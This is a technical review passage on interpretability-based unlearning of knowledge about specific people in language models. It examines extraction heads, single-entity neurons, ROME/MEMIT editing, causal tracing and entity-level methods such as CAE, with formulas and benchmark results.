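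The additive account rests on a small dataset, mostly about categories such as sports and countries, and the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. The account is also more complicated in a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. There, a head that attended only to the words of the relation still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because facts about the athletes had already moved from their names to those words. When the researchers blocked that transfer, the head no longer favoured the right sport.

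### What disabling the heads would do

Switching off the heads that extract a fact, to make a model forget that Michael Jordan played basketball, for example, would also affect what the model recalls about many other people. The head whose weights the Google DeepMind team used for their classifier, in layer 16 of Pythia 2.8B, is one of the main heads that extract athletes' sports. It also copies the sport back into the vector at the last token of the name, where several other important heads read it, so switching it off would weaken those heads too, for every athlete. GPT-2 also relies on shared heads. Geva and colleagues found seven that each extracted the answer for at least 10 percent of the prompts.

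The facts about Jordan would also remain in the model. A change in layer 16 cannot affect the vector at his name in layer 6, where the classifier could already identify most athletes' sports. Anyone with access to the activations could still read the facts, and a differently worded question might reach them through other heads. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for instead editing the layers that look up facts.

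Disabling the heads might not stop the model from answering, because of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model by replacing one attention layer's output at the final position with that layer's output from other prompts. In its examples, a later attention layer then contributed more than usual to the original answer, and later MLP layers, which usually lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. The compensation was partial, but for most prompts and layers, removing a layer changed the answer's score by less than that layer had directly contributed.

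A related effect occurs in many newer models even when no component has been switched off. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when that layer added more. Switching off a head could therefore also reduce the correction that follows it, so the net effect might be smaller than the head's direct contribution suggests. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the older measurements may not apply to current models.

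### When extraction could be a good target

The argument about harm to other people assumes that the engineer switches off a whole head. A narrower edit is possible in principle. If $v$ is Jordan's person representation at the layer where the head reads it, the engineer could replace the head's matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W\left(I-\frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\right).$$

The head then reads nothing from Jordan's vector, since $W'v=0$. For another person with vector $u$, its output becomes

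$$W'u=Wu-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,Wv,$$

so the damage depends on how much the two vectors overlap. Suppose another basketball player's vector has the same length as Jordan's and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, and the head used to promote "basketball" equally for both. The edit would remove 80 percent of that promotion for the other player as well.

Such an edit would work best if people's vectors overlapped little and a few heads extracted nearly all the facts about a person, with no other parts of the model able to take over. The results for Pythia and the model that McGrath and colleagues studied suggest that other parts often can. The edit would also only stop the model from giving the facts, because the person representation would still contain them. That might be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for one that publishes them. Another person-specific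 approach is to make the model treat the name as unknown, which can reduce the heads' attention to it.

The best evidence that disrupting attention can remove a model's knowledge of chosen people comes from Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*. They copy the model and divide all the copy's attention scores by a temperature $\tau>1$, which spreads each head's attention more evenly over the text. The copy still writes grammatical sentences, but its predictions of facts are much less certain. They then train the original model to match the copy's predictions on the forget set, and use a separate loss to preserve the original's answers on the retain set.

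On a small group of real people, smoothing with a retain loss raised the forgetting score from 36.8 to 79.6, while the score for comparable people fell only from 61.4 to 55.8. NPO with the same retain loss raised the forgetting score to 72.1 but reduced the score for comparable people to 27.3. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.5 to 68.8 percent.

This is a good result for the method but weak evidence for targeting extraction heads. On TOFU, smoothing only layers 6 to 8 of the copy worked almost as well as smoothing every layer, and these layers come well before the upper layers where Geva and colleagues saw most extraction. Smoothing them could disrupt how the model joins the parts of a name or looks up facts. The original model also learns only from the copy's predictions, so this is output-level unlearning, and the loss does not require the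 model's own heads to change in the same way.

Extraction heads specialise in kinds of fact more than in people, so they are a poor target for removing one person but may be a better one for stopping a model from giving one kind of fact about everyone. Their categories are loose, however. When Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 varied prompts through Pythia, the words that one of its sport heads promoted most strongly included "tennis", "beer" and "gun".

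## Single neurons that respond to one person

A neuron that responded to only one person would be a much more precise target than an extraction head. Neuroscientists have long debated the similar idea of a "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona and colleagues looked for such neurons in language models, calling them entity cells because a cell might respond to a place or a film instead of a person.

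They searched seven models for neurons that match 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Only 48 of the entities are people, including a few gods and legendary figures such as Thor and King Arthur. Another 82 are places, 6 are organisations, and most of the remaining 64 are films and television series. The clearest results come from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons.

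### Finding the cell

The search looks for a neuron that is unusually active whenever the entity's name appears, whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Yona and colleagues first measured each neuron's average activation $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 general statements, such as one about where the Eiffel Tower is. They then recorded its activation $a$ at the entity's name in prompts like "The age of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama", and standardised it as $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$. The neuron's stability score is

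$$S=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(z)^2}{\operatorname{std}(z)+\epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken across the prompts about that entity and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate entity cell.

Suppose one neuron has $z$ values of 6 and 8 on two prompts about Obama. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is $7^2/1 = 49$. Another neuron has values of 2 and 16. Its mean is higher, at 9, but its standard deviation is 7, so its score is $9^2/7 \approx 11.6$. The first neuron ranks higher because it responds to Obama more consistently.

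Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could score highly by chance. A weakly active neuron with values of 1.00 and 1.02 would score 102 and beat both of the others, and some such coincidences are likely among half a million neurons. The score also doesn't compare Obama with other people, so a neuron that responds equally to every American president could score as well as one that responds only to Obama.

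In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top cell was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 percent of the entities, including all 48 people. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also ordinary words. This fits the evidence that enrichment begins in the early MLP layers. However, the score may favour early layers, because the vector at the name contains less information from the surrounding text in those layers and so varies less between prompts.

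### Reversing a cell's output

To find out whether the model uses these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor $\alpha$, which they lowered in 20 steps from 1 (no change) to −3. When $\alpha$ was −3 for Obama's neuron (neuron 10941 in layer 2), recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123 of its normal level, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

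Across all the entities, 131 of the 200 neurons passed automatic checks based on this test. The checks also covered whether the neuron was in an early layer and whether the model still worked properly.

A factor of −3 does much more than switch the neuron off. Scaling a neuron with activation $n$ and output vector $w^{\text{out}}$ by $\alpha$ changes the residual stream by

$$(\alpha-1)\,n\,w^{\text{out}}.$$

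Switching the neuron off ($\alpha=0$) removes its normal contribution to the stream. Setting $\alpha$ to −3 subtracts four times that contribution, which pushes the stream in the opposite direction. The result for Obama therefore doesn't show how much the model would forget if an engineer deleted the neuron.

Cells for people passed these checks in 26 of 48 cases (54 percent), compared with 105 of 152 (69 percent) for other entities. Fame doesn't guarantee a usable cell, since the cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed.

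### Recalling a person without the name

The injection test asks whether a cell can make the model recall an entity that the prompt does not mention. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "In what city was X born?" At the X, in the cell's layer, they set all the neurons to their average values across entities. This makes the model treat X as an entity without specifying which one. They then changed only the chosen cell, to

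$$m+\alpha(v-m),$$

where $m$ is the cell's average value across entities and $v$ is its value for the entity in question.

Injecting the right cell recovered 63.3 percent of the answers the model could otherwise give, compared with 1.8 percent for a cell belonging to another entity. A single cell was enough for 41 of 79 entities. These results are stronger evidence than the ablation test, because many disturbances can stop a model from answering a question, but making it produce the right answer about someone whose name is missing is much harder.

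These numbers are probably somewhat too high. Yona and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and kept the best for each entity, and the highest values push the neuron far outside its normal range. They also scored mostly the first token of the answer, so an injection could count as a success by making a related word more likely without recovering the whole fact. In a broader version of the test, an entity passed if injection restored at least 30 percent of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat both the wrong cell and no injection. Of the 131 entities whose cells had passed the ablation checks, 74 passed with one cell, and only one more passed when up to five cells were allowed.

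### Weaker results in other models

The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen models. This table applies the broader injection test, with up to five cells per entity, to the entities whose cells passed the ablation checks:

| Model | Entities that passed the ablation checks, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
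| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, reversing a neuron disrupted recall for 40 entities, but injection restored the answer for only 5 of them, so most of these neurons seem to contribute to recall without identifying the entity on their own. In OLMo 7B, a larger share passed the injection test, but reversing a neuron also harmed recall of the comparison entity. The top neurons in these four models tend to be spread over more layers, and deeper ones, than in Qwen.

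The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B has almost the same neurons as the original. The top neuron was identical for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the ablation checks. In Qwen3 8B, a newer model in the same family, the top neurons are still mostly in early layers, but the comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy. Yona and colleagues therefore also report a test in which they reversed the London neuron and compared the effects on London and Paris. They suggest that differences in training data could explain why the neurons are clearer in some models than in others, but nobody has tested this.

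### Would an entity cell be a good target?

Where a working neuron exists, an engineer can find it with a few prompts and no training, and doesn't need to list the facts to be removed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same neuron usually responds to the person's aliases, misspellings of their name, and their name in other languages.

Some entities share a cell, though. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top cell for Helen of Troy is also the top cell for the city of Troy, and it passed the ablation checks for the city but not for Helen. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a top cell. Several of the entries for people are just first names, such as David, Paul and Peter, and reversing the cell for one of these names might affect many people who have it.

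There are also too few neurons for everyone to have one. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen 2.5 7B contain 113,664 neurons, while English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles. A model may have a separate neuron for Obama because he appears so often in its training data, but it cannot have one for every person it stores information about. Morand and colleagues found that the last token of a rare name often does not encode the whole name, which also suggests that not everyone has their own neuron. Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities, and the people most likely to request removal may have no neuron to target.

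The Google DeepMind team's work on Michael Jordan is another reason for caution. An entity cell should matter for every fact about him, but in Pythia 2.8B mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. Both results could be right, since the models differ and the team did not reverse the neurons' outputs. The team's search also started at layer 2, while 9 of the 26 people's cells that passed in Qwen 2.5 7B are in layer 1. But Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity in their causal checks, which is too few to show that reversing a cell removes everything the model knows about a person.

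Even if deleting a person's entity cell did stop the model from answering every question about them, the facts might still be in the model. The cell's output vector could contain many facts about the person, in which case deleting the cell would erase them. Or the vector could mainly identify the person, so that later layers can look up the facts. Yona and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the cells as access points to facts distributed across the model. Hochman and colleagues' results support this, since they found that Qwen3 8B keeps processing a subject until layer 8 on average, which is after the layers that contain most entity cells.

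If the neuron is only an access point, reversing it blocks one route to the information about the person but doesn't erase that information. Another part of the prompt might still lead to it, as might a second route of the kind Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. Retraining the model on a few facts about the person could also restore access to the rest. Yona and colleagues did not test this.

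### Making the change permanent

All of these interventions happen while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. In one case study, Yona and colleagues also changed a fact, the name of Obama's wife. They optimised a vector to add at Obama's name, again only at run time, so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer and still complete six other facts about him correctly.

Nobody appears to have published a permanent version of the ablation for an entity cell, though it would be easy to make. Replacing the neuron's output vector $w^{\text{out}}$ with $-3\,w^{\text{out}}$ in the weights has the same effect as multiplying its activation by −3. However, the edit would apply to all text, including text in which the neuron does something unrelated to the person. It would also be easy to undo by dividing the edited vector by −3. Setting the vector to zero would prevent that, but it is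 the weaker intervention and leaves the neuron's input pattern intact, so retraining would need to rebuild only one vector to reconnect the name to the facts.

Researchers have permanently removed neurons chosen in other ways. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes two methods from 2023. DEPN selects neurons by a measure based on gradients for private data, and Selective Pruning selects them by their relative importance. A later method, MANU, is designed for models that take images as well as text. According to *PPU-Bench* (2026), it gives each neuron $n$ the score

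$$S_n=\frac{I(D_f,n)}{I(D_r,n)+\epsilon},$$

where $I$ combines four measures of how active the neuron is, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. It then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Unlike the stability score, this one directly penalises neurons that also matter for other people.

MANU had almost no effect in the closest available test. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught three sizes of Qwen3-VL about 60 invented people, then tried to remove five of them with MANU. All three models answered 98.57 percent of questions about those five people's attributes correctly both before and after pruning. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of a person is distributed across the model.

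That inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Accuracy on the other 55 people stayed at 100 percent, so MANU may have pruned too few neurons, or the wrong ones, to have any effect. The models had also only just learned about these people through fine-tuning, which may not produce an entity cell like Obama's. The result shows that permanently deleting neurons does not guarantee forgetting, but deleting a well-chosen entity cell might still work.

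Parts of the model that come before any neuron also hold information about a person. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that adversarial prompts or retraining can often bring back knowledge after researchers edit a model's weights to remove it. They suspect this happens partly because most methods ignore the embedding layer, which supplies each token's initial vector. Deleting a neuron in layer 2 would leave those vectors unchanged.

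### How cleanly neurons separate concepts

Entity cells would be less surprising if most neurons had a single purpose, as some researchers argued in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata looks separately at a neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles in Qwen3 32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

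A neuron for one person can also respond to related people and objects. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have either a single use or one that matters far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that the model occasionally uses for tornadoes. An engineer who permanently reversed such a neuron might not notice the damage to its rarer use.

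Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the idea that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts at the same moment, but it casts doubt on relying on a single neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still serve unrelated facts at different times. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

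If neurons are clean, changing one should do little harm to unrelated knowledge. But a model's knowledge of a person could still depend on hundreds of clean neurons, such as those for a profession, a city or a first name, most of which the model also uses for other people. Larger models may rely less on any single neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

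In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which is a reason to check what remains after a model stops answering. Reversing an entity cell would have the same weakness if it only blocks access to facts stored in later layers.

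## Editing the early MLP layers where facts about a person are looked up

An engineer could edit the MLP layers that look up facts about a person by changing a whole weight matrix at once, even if no single neuron represents that person. Researchers first developed such edits to correct models, not to make them forget. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces one fact by altering one matrix in one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME along with causal tracing, an experiment used to look for the layers a fact depends on.

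### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching in which both prompts are about the same person, but one of them is damaged. Take the prompt "Pierre Curie's area of work is", which should end in "physics". In a first, clean run, the researcher records every vector in the model. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the name's tokens, and the probability of "physics" falls. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue from there. The indirect effect of that vector is

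$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{physics})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{physics}).$$

If the noise lowers the probability from 60 to 5 percent and restoring one vector raises it to 25 percent, the indirect effect is 20 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15, about a third of the way through the model, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but only in the last layers, just before the model answers.

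### Rewriting one fact with ROME

ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. At each token, the layer multiplies $W$ by the list of neuron activations, $k$, and adds the result, $Wk$, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store in which each $k$ is a key and $Wk$ is the value it retrieves. At the last token of a name, the key identifies the person and the value contains facts about them.

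Suppose an engineer wants the model to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The engineer first finds Curie's key, $k_*$. This is the average of the neuron activations at the last token of "Pierre Curie" when the model is run on the name after each of 50 short random openings.

An optimiser then searches for the new value, $v_*$, a vector that would make the model answer "medicine" if the MLP layer produced it at that token. The model's weights stay fixed during the search. A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a", which protects the model's other information about him.

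The last step changes $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. This has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix. The matrix $C=KK^{\top}$ measures which directions are common among keys, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector $\Lambda$ is the required change in output, scaled so that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector, so it moves every key's output along the same direction, by different amounts.

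Those amounts determine the damage to other people. For someone with key $u$, the new output is

$$\hat Wu=Wu+s\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}u}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Suppose keys have only two entries, the first large for every scientist and the second specific to Curie. Let Curie's key be (3, 1), let another physicist's be (3, 0), and let $C$ be diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Without $C^{-1}$, the other physicist would receive 90 percent of Curie's change ($s=9/10$). With $C^{-1}$, the share falls to about 8 percent ($s=0.09/1.09$), because the edit relies mostly on the entry specific to Curie.

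Meng and colleagues made this edit to GPT-2. The model then wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field did not change. They also tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. In GPT-2, the false answer became more likely than the true one for 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit.

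Using ROME for removal can introduce false details about a person. After an edit changed Curie's field, the model generated text saying that Curie had invented a vaccine, which was plausible for the new field but not part of the edit. A person who had asked to be forgotten might reasonably object to such a false detail more than to the original facts.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME is meant for one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. It no longer requires each new key to retrieve its value exactly. It minimises the total squared error over new and old facts together, which gives the update

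$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to change, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired and current outputs. $C_0$ has the same role as $C$ but includes a constant factor that sets how strongly to protect old facts.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds how the layer 8 vector at the end of the name would have to change to produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

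After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7 percent of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent, down slightly from 27.0 percent. After 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another, it gave the new answer for 21.0 percent of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

### Why replacing facts does not remove a person

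After the edit to his field, GPT-2 should still link Pierre Curie to Marie Curie, Paris and the Nobel Prize. ROME's loss includes a term to preserve such links. To remove him with these edits, an engineer would have to list every fact the model stores about him, and any fact left off the list would remain. Each edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, so questions whose answer is the person's name need separate edits.

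Editing several facts about the same person causes another difficulty. The key comes from the name's last token, before the model has processed the question, so every fact about Curie has practically the same key. A matrix can return only one vector for a given key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that later ROME and MEMIT edits to a subject disturb the earlier ones, and suggests that the shared key is the cause.

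For removal, though, a shared key could be an advantage. The engineer would need only one new value for Curie, provided that later layers couldn't extract any facts about him from it. ROME isn't designed to find such a value, since it optimises $v_*$ for the answer to a single question and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

The original fact may also remain in the model after an edit. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT add an amplified signal that overrides the old knowledge without erasing it, and later attention layers attend disproportionately to that signal. *The Anatomy of an Edit* similarly finds that, after a successful edit, attention in the middle and later layers mostly promotes the new answer.

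### Hase's objection to tracing

The case for editing particular layers rested on causal tracing, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing was a poor guide to which layers to edit. Meng's team had compared averages over many facts. Hase's team instead traced 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to replace there than a fact with a weak effect.

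The size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well an edit there would work. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent. ROME could replace many facts by editing layer 6, even though their tracing effects were strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

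ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects failure at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and GPT-2. They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the correct answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across all their variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

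They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. This is convenient for correcting a model, because almost any layer will do, but an edit meant to remove a person may leave the original fact in other layers. Their measure checks whether the model's answer changed, so an edit at layer 6 could pass while layers 16 to 20 still held the fact.

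### Lookup layers against traced layers

Guo and colleagues reply that the problem comes from ranking parts of the model by their effect on the final answer, as causal tracing does. They argue that this ranking favours parts that extract a fact and put it into the requested form, and that a better target is the set of MLP layers that first add the fact to the person representation.

They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with 1,567 athletes from the dataset behind *Fact Finding*. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two. For comparison, they also chose parts of the model by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. In Gemma 7B both methods mostly selected later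 MLP layers, though in Gemma 2 9B causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers.

The edit was ordinary fine-tuning restricted to the chosen parts of the model, not ROME. It trained the model to give a false sport for a forget set of 16 or 64 athletes, the correct sport for the other athletes, and normal predictions on general text. The lookup, traced and randomly chosen sets of parts all had the same number of trainable weights.

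All the edits worked about equally well on the original prompt, but their results differed when the researchers asked in another way. On a multiple-choice question with four sports, only the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport with any consistency. They chose it more often than models edited with the other methods, by more than 40 percentage points.

They then ran a relearning test, in which they retrained each model on the true sports of half the forgotten athletes and tested it on the other half. This restored up to 63 percent of the forgotten facts after edits to traced parts, but only about 20 percent after edits to lookup layers. A model that didn't know the athletes' sports would guess about a third of them correctly, since there were only three to choose from. If the 20 percent is plain accuracy, the model had mostly kept the false sports it had been taught.

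The probes gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes outside the forget set and applied them to the forgotten ones. After edits to traced parts, the probes still detected the true sport in early layers, with peak accuracy close to 100 percent. After edits to lookup layers, they detected it least often, and detected the false sport earlier and more consistently. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because edits to late layers leave the earlier vectors unchanged.

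Another experiment removed a whole category by training the model to stop naming basketball as the sport of any basketball player. This table gives the accuracy for each choice of weights, with the last column showing accuracy on a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | All other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | General knowledge |
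|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching looks perfect in the first two columns, but in the multiple-choice format the model still picks basketball 76.7 percent of the time. Training the lookup layers avoids this, and training the whole model largely does too. In the relearning results, training the whole model, all MLP layers or even randomly chosen parts was also competitive with training the lookup layers. In Gemma 2 9B, several of these baselines did about as well on the probes. The experiments therefore give strong evidence against training the parts that output tracing selects, and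 weaker evidence that training the lookup layers is better than using no selection.

The lookup layers do have an advantage when the size of the edit is fixed. In another set of experiments, Guo and colleagues edited the model only by setting some weights to zero. They could stop the model from naming basketball on the original prompt with fewer zeros when they chose the weights by attribution patching or causal tracing, but the effect carried over to multiple-choice questions only when the zeros were in the lookup layers.

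None of these edits removes a person from a model. The athlete experiments changed one attribute with three possible values, and nobody checked whether the models could still give an athlete's team, birthplace or spouse. Edits to CounterFact facts covered many more relations, and editing the lookup layers again gave the best results on multiple choice. But that dataset has 21,919 facts about 20,391 subjects, so most subjects have only one. Relearning on this dataset restored no more than 7 percent after any method, so it could not show which method worked better.

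The result may not extend to all the facts about a person. In Pythia, mostly different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan, so training the lookup layers on his sport might barely change the neurons that supply his birthplace.

### When the location is known in advance

Hase and Guo disagree partly because nobody knows where a trained model keeps a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights, leaving out a few parts such as the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. They then tried to remove the email addresses, phone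 numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of three groups while preserving those of the other three.

Leading unlearning methods suppressed the answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks. So location can matter a lot for removal, even though Hase's team found it hardly mattered for replacing an answer.

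This case is unusually favourable because the forgotten and retained people had separate weights by design, while facts about a real person share many weights with facts about other people. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the effect of such sharing by varying only the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models with less overlap between representations retained more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Editing exactly the right weights for a person could therefore still damage other knowledge.

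### Deleting everything about a named person

There is very little research on editing early layers to delete everything a model knows about a real person. One way to adapt an editing method to this task is to replace each answer with a refusal. Li and colleagues tried this with 40 general facts in Llama 2 7B. ROME and MEMIT both damaged the model so badly that its score on facts it should have kept fell to 0.04 or below. AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that limits its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, performed much better. Because all the forgotten questions can share the same refusal, Li and colleagues also tried joining several questions into one and making a single edit. With this change, ROME and MEMIT outperformed the standard unlearning methods.

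The closest work to deleting a whole person is by Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*. Their method, CAE, starts by collecting facts about someone, such as Jackie Chan, from Wikidata and turning them into prompts, with paraphrases. About 70 are enough. For each prompt $j$, it looks for a change $\delta_j$ to the vector $h_j$ at the last token of the name that makes the model answer that it doesn't know. Left alone, these changes can point in conflicting directions, so CAE adds the penalty

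$$\lambda\,\Big\lVert (h_j+\delta_j)-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i<j}(h_i+\delta_i)\Big\rVert^2,$$

which pulls each changed vector towards the average of the ones before it. In effect, the method looks for one value that makes the model plead ignorance whatever the question. It then writes the changes into several MLP layers with MEMIT's formula.

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 people from RWKU, removing one person at a time. A good result is a low score for the target and high scores for neighbours.

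| Method | Llama 3 8B: target | Llama 3 8B: neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B: target | Llama 3.1 8B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 36.9 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 79.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |

On Llama 3, CAE lowers the target score by 10 points more than NPO does, while neighbours score almost the same. Even plain MEMIT matches NPO's forgetting and does less damage. On Llama 3.1, CAE lowers the target score by only 2.7 points more than NPO does, and neighbours score 1.3 points lower.

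CAE's advantage looks more doubtful against a stronger version of NPO, which perturbs the model's activations during training to make the forgetting more robust. In a comparison on ten people with Llama 3, this version scored 15.5 on the target and 63.4 on neighbours, while CAE scored 12.9 and 53.5. CAE therefore removed slightly more knowledge of the target but did considerably more damage to knowledge of the neighbours.

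One experiment tested the location directly by taking the keys from the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the name. On the same ten people, this gave 14.2 on the target and 51.4 on neighbours. Using the name was better on both measures, but only by one or two points, which is a small difference if the person representation is supposed to be what makes the edit work.

Simpler edits again do poorly on multiple-choice questions. On RWKU's multiple-choice questions about the target, Llama 3 scored 75.9 before any edit, 81.8 after MEMIT and 30.0 after CAE. CAE is less reliable when a question doesn't name the person, as expected, because the edit is tied to the last token of the name.

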